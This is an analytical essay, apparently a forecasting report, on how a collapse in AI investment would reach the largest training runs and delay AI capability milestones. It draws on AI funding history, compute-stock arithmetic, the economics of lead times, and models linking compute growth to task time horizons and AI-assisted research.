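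The council may have wanted that conclusion from the start. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), writing that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill, who was not a neutral judge, claimed in 1982 that the changes he prompted had helped AI research at Edinburgh to flourish. That year, two other advisers recommended a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities", which suggests that the laboratory was still short of resources nine years after the report.

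In the United States, most AI funding came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Technology's Stories, a history site, gives the usual account, in which DARPA lost patience with AI's unkept promises and began cutting funding in the early 1970s. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes a milder change. A 1969 law required military research to have a direct military use, so DARPA asked for more practical results, but its funding for the three main university laboratories hardly fell. However, it moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute.

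Large-scale funding for speech recognition stopped in 1976 and did not return until 1984. DARPA had committed $3 million a year for five years from 1971 to systems that understand speech, and had intended to fund a further five. It ended the programme after the first five because some of its managers thought the systems had missed their targets. During the gap, IBM continued the work with its own money and hired James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach to speech under the DARPA programme.

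The field as a whole kept growing. Haigh found that membership of the main American AI society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Funding per member may have fallen, and membership doesn't measure how quickly research advanced. But the growth fits a shift of money away from a few projects better than it fits a general collapse.

### The bust of the late 1980s

The next boom also had commercial backing. Its main product was the expert system, a program that applied hundreds of rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The computer maker DEC said two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. Venture capitalists funded dozens of companies, some of which sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers. In 1983, DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a $1 billion program.

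The commercial market failed first. Cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun and others undercut the Lisp machines. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that expert systems lost customers because they needed constant maintenance. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford a similar team.

A 1997 review put North American sales of expert systems at about $250 million a year, or 70% of the commercial AI market. Popular histories describe a billion-dollar AI industry in the 1980s. These figures suggest that the market shrank by roughly two-thirds, but they may not cover the same products and countries.

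Public funding held up for longer, as the National Research Council's figures show.

| US federal funding for AI research, $ million | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, basic and applied | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| DARPA, basic research only | 22 | 34 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

DARPA cut its basic AI research funding by 18% in 1988, but total funding still grew because other agencies spent more. DARPA had dropped its self-driving army vehicle project at the end of 1987 and was shifting its focus to high-performance computing. Its deeper cuts came in the 1990s, when its information sciences budget, which paid for basic AI research along with other work, fell 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

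Haigh calls the whole period a two-decade slump, by far the longest of these busts, though it isn't defined by funding alone. Research on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, so records of "AI" funding probably overstate the cut. AI-related patents rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although some of the increase came from changes to the rules on patenting algorithms. South Korea increased its AI funding while the American field shrank.

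Computers also continued to improve during earlier busts, because banks, offices and households kept buying them. AI researchers who had lost their grants could still expect much faster machines a few years later. That would be less true today, because AI customers supply so much of the chip industry's income that a large cut in their orders could slow hardware development too.

### How AI in 2026 compares

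In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the expert systems boom with the present one and warns that a commercial bust also affects research funding. How closely 2026 resembles either earlier boom depends on who pays, how long the equipment lasts, how many buyers there are and what customers want.

| | Telecoms in 2000 | Commercial AI in the mid-1980s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Debt and shares | Government contracts, venture capital and corporate budgets | Hyperscalers' profits, share sales and growing debt |
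| Main asset | Fibre, usable for over 20 years | Lisp machines, soon overtaken by workstations | Chips, useful for about four to six years |
| Main buyers | Established telephone companies and many newcomers | DARPA and large companies | Four hyperscalers and a few AI developers |
| Demand | Doubling yearly, far below expectations | Weak once customers saw the upkeep | Strong, with compute scarce |

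The hyperscalers' profits from other businesses make a fall as deep as the one in telecoms less likely. Global Crossing, for example, had no advertising profits to support it while it waited for customers. But neoclouds that rely on borrowing look more like the telecoms newcomers, and an 80% cut in their spending would not be surprising in a severe bust. If the four largest hyperscalers' planned spending of $720–740 billion fell by 52%, as telecoms spending did, they would still spend around $350 billion a year.

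Total spending is harder to predict when there are few buyers. If four companies spent equal amounts and one halved its spending, the total would fall by an eighth, whereas the same cut by one of hundreds of buyers would barely change the total. Haigh thinks AI was vulnerable in its early decades partly because a few laboratories depended on a few sponsors. But a few rich buyers competing with one another may be slower to cut spending than many indebted ones.

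Demand is the clearest difference between today and the 1980s. DEC's 59 maintainers were a sign that the product cost too much to use, whereas Anthropic's revenue has risen more than sevenfold in under a year. Strong demand offers less protection against a bust like the one in telecoms, where investment halved while internet traffic grew ninefold. Use of AI could also multiply while its suppliers cut back, if they had built for even faster growth or if prices fell too far.

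### Booms that ended differently

These cases are all famous because they ended badly, so a forecaster who studied only them would expect every boom to end in a bust. They can suggest how deep a cut might be if an AI bust happens, but not how likely one is. There are too few of them for a reliable average, and the telecoms bust coincided with a recession that reduced investment elsewhere.

Even around 2000, how far and how long investment fell depended on the industry. US business investment in information technology as a whole fell by 17% in 2001, hardly changed in 2002 and rose by 15.5% in 2003. By then it was within 4% of its level at the end of 2000. Doms attributes more than two-thirds of the 2001 drop in technology spending to telecoms companies.

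Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, were new and disputed at about the same time as expert systems. Haigh notes that both came out of research laboratories and attracted start-ups with close ties to universities, and that their inventors won computing's highest award. Databases became standard in large companies, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

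## How a fall in total spending reaches the largest training runs

If companies halve their spending on data centres, the largest training run doesn't shrink by half, and it may not shrink at all for a year or more. People often confuse yearly capital expenditure with the total stock of compute, or with the compute a developer gives to one training run. Capital expenditure adds chips to the stock, and a training run uses part of the stock for a few months.

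### Why the stock keeps growing after a cut

Suppose the world's compute stock is 100 units. In a year companies add 120 and 15 wear out, so the stock reaches 205. If companies halve their spending and add only 60, the stock still grows by 45%, to 145. To stop it growing, they would have to cut purchases from 120 to 15, or by nearly 90%.

If purchases stay low, the stock of AI chips grows more and more slowly, because a larger stock loses more to wear each year. Cheaper chips partly make up for this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that a dollar has bought about 30% more AI computing each year.

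| Compute stock | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut, stock grows 105% a year | 100 | 205 | 420 | 862 |
| Purchases halve and stay at 60 | 100 | 145 | 183 | 216 |
| Spending halves, but a dollar buys 30% more each year | 100 | 145 | 201 | 272 |

Even with cheaper chips, the stock after three years is less than a third of what it would have been without the cut, though it does not shrink.

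The real stock of AI chips has been growing faster than in this example. It roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's measure of how many Nvidia H100 chips would supply the same computing power. If buyers had bought half as many chips that year, the stock would still have doubled.

### How much of the stock one run uses

The compute in a training run depends on four things:

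world stock × developer's share of it × part of that share given to the run × length of the run

A cut in capital expenditure directly affects only the world stock. Developers can offset it, or make it worse, through the other three.

A single training run uses a small share of a developer's computing capacity. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. At 30% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations in two months, so a two-month run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 64,000 H100s. Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the run would have taken up about 5% of that capacity.

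Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. Bengio and colleagues estimate that each of the largest training runs costs $500 million, about 5% of that bill.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer facing a deep cut could therefore protect its most important run by doing fewer experiments. Its algorithms would then improve more slowly, so progress could slow even if its largest run did not shrink.

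### Construction already under way

Compute keeps arriving after budgets fall because companies order it long before they can use it. A reader of Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, expected an AI bust to slow the technology far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Todd replied that past investment had already "baked in" much of the growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances might have attracted more money. The reader came to believe that a spiral of falling investment and weaker AI was less likely.

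Funding for data centres can be in place well before the money is spent, as it was for Anthropic's. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion before construction began, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Investors committed another $34.5 billion for the chips. They are releasing it in about 16 instalments as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The fall in neoclouds' shares and bonds in October 2026 came too late to affect those commitments.

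Installing chips can take much less time than finishing a building. The neocloud CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. An owner that runs short of money can finish a building and leave part of it empty, so a fall in spending would affect training runs sooner than construction times suggest.

The effect on the compute stock also lags the fall in spending. If companies halve their equipment orders in 2027 and 2028, and equipment takes two years to arrive, the stock will grow normally through 2028 and slowly in 2029 and 2030, when orders may have recovered.

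Developers' own spending can lag too. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026, but its spending sped up in the second half of the year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than earlier forecasts, and is on track to burn another $40 billion in 2027.

### Why bigger projects take longer

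Growth in compute could slow even without a bust. Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to continue. They argued that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because overestimating the returns would cost too much. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

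Each stage also takes longer than the one before, because larger projects run into new limits. Edelman and Ho estimate how the lead time, from planning a new model to releasing it, varies with the level of investment.

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
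| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

One best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. At the time of that estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times push the date to around 2035.

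A rough calculation shows where the five extra years come from. Multiplying $15 billion by 2.2 a little over five times gives $1 trillion. If each 2.2-fold increase takes a year, OpenAI reaches $1 trillion late in 2030. But a tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, and a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of that on a logarithmic scale, so it adds about four months. The first increase then takes 12 months, the next 16, the next 20 and so on, for a total of a little over nine years.

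The result depends heavily on how much lead times are assumed to grow. Elsewhere in the article, Edelman and Ho write as if they grow by eight months per tenfold expansion, but they also think four months is plausible, which would give a date in 2032. They concede that determined builders can work much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects typically take one to two years. Better tests of a model's economic value might also let investors judge a stage before its products go on sale.

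The slowdown had not shown up in the leading developers' spending by November 2026. You found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both well above 2.2-fold. One reason is that developers could avoid some of the wait by renting data centres that others had already built. Anthropic, for example, took over all of Colossus 1, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

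If investors commit money in stages, they can stop at each one, so disappointing returns could end an expansion that would have continued under a single huge commitment. But longer lead times mean that more capacity is already on its way when investors learn of the disappointing returns.

Edelman and Ho apply their argument to a developer's whole compute stock. They think the largest runs could escape the slowdown at first, because training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers gave training a larger share of the stock. If the stock grew 2.2-fold a year, that share would have to grow 2.3-fold a year. If a developer's largest run initially used 5% of its compute, its successors would need 11% after one year, 26% after two and 59% after three. In the fourth year, the largest run would need more compute than the developer had.

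### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A developer with money could also keep its runs growing by using chips that others use now. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its later central estimates for the five total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the 16 million running worldwide if chips took three months to go into service, or just over half of the 12 million running if they took six.

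The spare chips would protect one developer much better than all five. In the example where halved purchases slow the growth of the world stock from 105% to 45%, a developer that starts with 10% of the stock can keep doubling its compute each year by raising its share to 14% in the first year, 23% in the second and 40% in the third. If the five together start with 38% and all try this, they need 54% in the first year and 87% in the second, and in the third there aren't enough chips.

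The leading developers could not easily raise their share of world compute that far, because other companies have long-term contracts for much of the rest. Much of it also runs systems that its owners value highly, such as the ones that choose what people see on Instagram. And the leading developers are already using up the spare chips during the boom. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of world compute and their share grows by a third each year, they will have about 80% within five years. A bust in 2029 would therefore leave them much less room to increase their share than one in 2027.

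### Would a crash make training cheaper?

Chip rents would probably fall in a crash. If they fell by 40%, a developer could cut its budget by 40% and still rent the same amount of compute. Rents had risen by about 30% in the months before May 2026, when Epoch AI attributed the increase mostly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December, The Information had reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

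How much a developer saves depends on its contracts. About half of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter, $5 billion, was for short-term commitments at well above the price of multi-year deals, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). A fall in rents would reduce that part of the bill soonest. InterCapital reports that Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, allows either side to leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could use the clause to ask for a lower price in a slump, though SpaceX could also use it to ask for a higher one in a shortage.

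Low rents make the next few runs cheaper but leave less computing power for later ones, because an owner whose data centre earns 40% less has less reason to build another. The saving lasts only until the existing chips wear out or fall too far behind newer ones.

### Moving chips from customers to training

A developer can also move compute from serving customers to training. Anthropic used less than a third of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, so moving half of those chips would have increased the compute for research and training by at most 25%. But a single run that had been using 5% of the company's compute could have become about four times as large if it had received all the moved chips.

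The cost of moving chips from serving customers to training depends on how busy the chips are. Anthropic earned nearly seven dollars for each dollar it spent on serving customers, so taking chips away from paying customers would lose it far more than the chips cost. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how the company was already short of chips in the spring, when customers ran into usage limits and outages. If demand falls and leaves chips idle, moving them to training costs almost nothing.

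### Parent companies and suppliers

Google and Meta can pay for training out of advertising profits, and both own far more compute than their AI labs use. Google had perhaps 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and its lab, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million of them. On those figures, Google could more than double DeepMind's compute without buying more chips.

Other parts of Google want those chips too. Google rents much of its compute to other firms or uses it for other products, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). It expected just over half of its machine learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026. Anthropic is a customer of that business, so some of the compute DeepMind gained could come from Anthropic's supply. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs",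 as Forlini reports. In that case, the world's largest training run might keep growing, but at a different company.

Parent companies' support for their laboratories also depends more on outside investors than it used to. Todd notes that hyperscalers' revenues tend not to swing with the economy, but that debt now pays for much more of their construction. In June 2026 Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Nobody has yet seen how a hyperscaler would divide a smaller budget between its laboratory and its cloud customers.

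Independent developers can get financial help from their suppliers. In Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip financing, the chip designer Broadcom promised to cover up to $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. Lenders asked for 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which is also repaid last. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Broadcom has since backed a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

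These guarantees protect lenders more than they protect training. If Anthropic stopped paying for the chips in the first deal, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale. The chips would still exist, but Anthropic might not be able to train models on them. Suppliers can also change their minds before they sign. In August, two months before the worst of the autumn's falls in AI shares, Nvidia reduced a proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*).

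### Would governments step in?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that American developers would look for more defence work after a bust. In summer 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Such support depends on politics as well as need. By June 2026, according to the news aggregator Particle News, the Pentagon had ended its contracts with Anthropic and US officials had named the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was fighting the decision in court.

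Government funding would also have to be very large to replace lost investment. Anthropic is spending on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, while DARPA's Strategic Computing programme of the 1980s cost $1 billion in total, before adjusting for inflation. A government that regarded frontier AI as essential to its security could afford $40 billion. But ordinary defence contracts pay mostly for using models, so a developer that lost its investors would need a different kind of programme to replace them.

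Chatham House believes China's mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital gives its developers more protection from a market crash. It also says these developers favour smaller, cheaper models, so state money might keep Chinese research going through a bust without paying for the world's largest training runs.

### Why training could fall faster than the total

A developer loses revenue immediately if it stops serving customers, but postponing a training run reduces revenue later, if at all. A developer with a $9 billion compute bill might spend $3 billion of it on serving customers and $6 billion on research and training. If it cuts the total bill by 20% and takes the whole cut from research and training, that spending falls to $4.2 billion, a drop of 30%.

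Competition discourages developers from postponing their largest training runs. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) argues that OpenAI's rivals leave it little freedom to slow its expansion, even though the conditions that supported the expansion are getting worse. A developer in that position would probably cut experiments with distant benefits before it cut its next model.

A moderate fall in total investment can force a large spending cut at a company that depends on outside money. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Without investors or savings, it would have had to cut its spending by more than 60%. Anthropic is in a stronger position because, by Mowshowitz's count, it had used only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised by October 2026.

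OpenAI's plans also leave it exposed to weak revenue. Between February and July 2026, it raised its forecast for compute spending from $600 billion to $856 billion, while lowering its forecast of the cash it would use to $278 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). If the $856 billion and $278 billion forecasts cover the same years, OpenAI was counting on customers to pay for at least $578 billion of the compute. By the end of November, its annualized revenue was a fifth below target.

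A company has to pay for long-term contracts whether or not its revenue arrives. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year from 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn reported that in June, Anthropic's signed customer contracts were worth only about $10.8 billion in future revenue.

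A shortage of money constrains training when a developer has to order the next generation of chips. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, the company would still have plenty of chips in 2027, but paying for them out of its reserves would leave less money to order the chips for its largest runs in 2029 and 2030.

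## How much later AI arrives when compute grows more slowly

A developer that can't afford its next generation of chips will train weaker models than it had planned. To estimate the resulting delay, a forecaster has to know how strongly AI's abilities depend on compute. Whitfill and colleagues worked this out for the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

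### From compute to time horizon

The model starts by assuming that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is the efficiency gain from better algorithms and *F* is any smooth function. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by *γ*%, then

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

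Growth here is logarithmic, so a fourfold increase counts as twice as much growth as a doubling.

Better algorithms also take compute for experiments, which the model describes with a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

*E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. If experiments expand quickly, algorithms improve faster, which makes the next improvement harder to find, until the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. From then on,

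growth of *A* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth of *E*

At the recent pace of compute growth, this adjustment takes only months. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, *g*, and

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ* ÷ *β*) × *g*

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ* ÷ *β*. With those values, doubling training compute alone lengthens the time horizon by 37%. Doubling both training and experimental compute lengthens it by about 85%, once the extra experiments have had their full effect on algorithms.

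They treat *γ* as constant because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, with the time horizon doubling every seven months. If *γ* had been falling, growth in the time horizon would have slowed while compute growth did not. But compute growth hardly varied in those years, so nobody has seen how the time horizon responds when compute grows more slowly.

### A test on Llama and Qwen

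Whitfill and colleagues checked that *γ* is constant by comparing models within two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in how much compute went into them. The Llama models attempted METR's own tasks, under less careful conditions than METR normally uses. For the Qwen models, they inferred time horizons from other benchmarks.

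If *γ* is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line with the same slope for every model family. The 30 data points cover roughly a ten-thousandfold range of compute. A single slope explained 90.6% of their variation, after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level.

The largest models did worse than the fitted line predicted. One likely reason is that Meta trained its Llama models on the same text whether they had 8 billion or 405 billion parameters, and a larger model uses its compute less efficiently unless it also gets more text. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training loss, a measure of prediction error. This improved the fit to 94.9%.

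A curve in which *γ* falls as compute grows fits slightly better still, at 97.2%. This is only weak evidence of diminishing returns, because a more flexible curve almost always fits at least as well. But if returns do diminish this way, a compute slowdown causes longer delays, because each step in ability needs a larger increase in compute than the last.

The test covers only the direct link from training compute to ability. The algorithms in each family were fixed, so the test can't show whether running fewer experiments would slow the improvement of algorithms. In the model, this second link accounts for almost half of the effect of compute.

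### OpenAI's 2025 plan

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing per dollar would keep rising at its 2018–2025 pace, and that growth after 2030 would stay at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

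If compute grows more slowly, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay is only two years, or seven years in the version with diminishing returns.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because compute growth never recovers on this path. If growth falls permanently to a third of its trend, a milestone that was one year away arrives two years late, and one that was three years away arrives six years late. AI reaches 80% reliability on one-month tasks later than it reaches 50%, so more of the wait for 80% falls in the slow period and the delay is longer.

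OpenAI's planned computing spending has since grown from $350 billion, the figure in The Information's 2025 headline, to $856 billion in the company's forecast by July 2026, though the two totals may cover different years. In between, its annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), before stalling in the autumn. The larger total doesn't necessarily shorten the projected delay, which depends on how fast spending grows. If OpenAI spends most of the extra money in 2026 and 2027, growth after 2028 could be even slower than in the 2025 plan.

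Time horizons have also grown faster than the paper's trend. By June 2026 they were doubling about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that spring, could work for at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Reaching a working month, about 170 hours, would take roughly three and a half more doublings. AI would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in mid-2027 at the faster pace, or in spring 2028 at the paper's pace. A slowdown that began after AI reached this milestone would delay only harder ones.

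The faster pace is hard to reconcile with the model. If compute alone explained it, a developer whose compute had been growing fivefold a year would have needed it to grow about 17-fold a year instead. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, which falling chip prices would turn into a little over fivefold growth in compute. Something else must have been speeding up progress, at least for a time.

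### A rule for temporary slumps

A funding slump might last a few years and then end. For a milestone that AI reaches after the slump, a simple rule gives the delay:

delay = *T* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *f*)

*T* is the length of the slump in years, *f* is compute growth during the slump as a fraction of trend growth, and *s* is the share of progress that doesn't depend on compute growth. During the slump, progress runs at *s* + (1 − *s*) × *f* of its normal pace, so each year loses (1 − *s*) × (1 − *f*) of a normal year's progress. Afterward, progress returns to its normal pace but remains behind where it would have been without the slump.

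| Delay from a two-year slump | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stops growing (*f* = 0) | 2 years | 1.8 years | 1 year | 0.2 years |
| Compute grows half as fast (*f* = 0.5) | 1 year | 0.9 years | 0.5 years | 0.1 years |

Whitfill and colleagues' main model sets *s* at zero. In an appendix they also let human researchers contribute to algorithms, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowers time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which corresponds to an *s* of about 0.1. If a shortage of money also stopped a developer from hiring, this small difference would disappear.

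The fraction *f* also has to be calculated from logarithmic growth. If compute normally grows fivefold a year and the slump reduces that to a doubling, *f* is log 2 ÷ log 5, or 0.43. In the deeper slump, where companies halve their spending for three years while chips keep getting cheaper, the world's compute stock grows 2.7-fold instead of 8.6-fold, so *f* is 0.46. If the largest developers' compute followed the world stock, the delay would be 1.6 years with *s* at zero and 0.8 years with *s* at 0.5. That spending cut is about as deep as the one in American telecoms after 2000, so even a severe bust might delay AI by less time than the bust lasts.

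If a developer lost some of its existing chips, its compute would shrink, *f* would be negative, and the delay could be longer than the slump.

### Recovery and lasting slowdowns

The rule applies when compute growth returns exactly to trend. If compute then grows faster than the trend, developers make up some of the lost time. Suppose *s* is zero and compute stops growing for two years, then grows at 1.5 times its usual rate for three years. Each of those three years makes up half a year, so a milestone reached afterwards is only six months late. A milestone reached during the catch-up is between six months and two years late.

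Catching up at that speed would be difficult. If the trend is fivefold growth a year, growing 1.5 times as fast on a log scale means 11-fold growth a year, and chip manufacturers would probably have cut investment during the slump. But a single developer could recover quickly if it bought the chips of failed rivals.

Better algorithms may help AI catch up after a slump, because many of them work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm adds nothing until a developer has enough training compute to use it. Researchers could then keep finding improvements during a slump with little visible benefit, and AI would advance unusually fast once compute started growing again.

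If growth never recovers, the delay depends on how far away the milestone was when the slowdown began:

delay = *D* × (1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*) − 1)

where *D* is the number of years it would have taken at the normal pace. If compute growth halves for good and *s* is zero, a milestone four years away arrives four years late. A two-year slump of the same depth would delay it by one year. With *s* at 0.5, the lasting slowdown costs about 16 months.

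### Can AI do the research instead?

These delays would be much shorter if AI could keep improving algorithms with little new compute. Developers report that AI already does a good deal of their research. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Claude's share of the progress may also differ from its share of the work, because it could be leading the easier projects.

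OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Until June, agents had done less work in total than people. They still needed help with longer jobs, and people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that faster coding lets researchers test more ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common. If half of a researcher's time goes to non-coding work that can't be skipped, even instant coding would at most double their output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

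The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing people and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the judgement.

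On METR's central figures, AI's help accounts for about 38% of the current pace of progress (0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 1.9). If that share continued without growth in compute, and the rest depended entirely on that growth, *s* would be 0.38 and a two-year halt in compute growth would delay AI by about 15 months.

### Experiments still need chips

AI's help may itself depend on growing compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula proposed by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

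software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do but compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%. To double the rate of progress, a developer must double compute as well. Tadepalli reasons that a sensible developer would do so, since extra ideas are more useful when there are enough chips to test them. About 45% of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI would then be due to compute, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%. By the same calculation as before, *s* falls to about 0.21, and a two-year halt delays AI by about 19 months.

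This argument assumes that more compute is available at the same price. Tadepalli calculates that METR's 80% could be right if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. That may be plausible, since SpaceX could charge two to three times the usual price in the summer of 2026.

METR expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments at Anthropic over the following twelve months. Tadepalli explains that the company can add more compute, but it couldn't do so in a funding slump. One Anthropic researcher told METR that coding was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute.

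OpenAI also describes compute as a limit on progress, and says it may matter more as other limits disappear. In August, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, the computing power assigned to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether researchers can replace compute and got two opposite answers. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when wages rose and computing became much cheaper. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above one if a developer can easily use more of one input in place of the other and zero if it needs both in fixed proportions. The estimate was 2.58 when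 they counted compute directly, but about zero when they counted the number of experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its largest models.

Twenty-seven yearly observations are too few to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every developer always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Later estimates for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that experiments took about nine times as much compute as final training runs. The error wouldn't matter if the ratio had stayed the same, but nobody knows whether it did.

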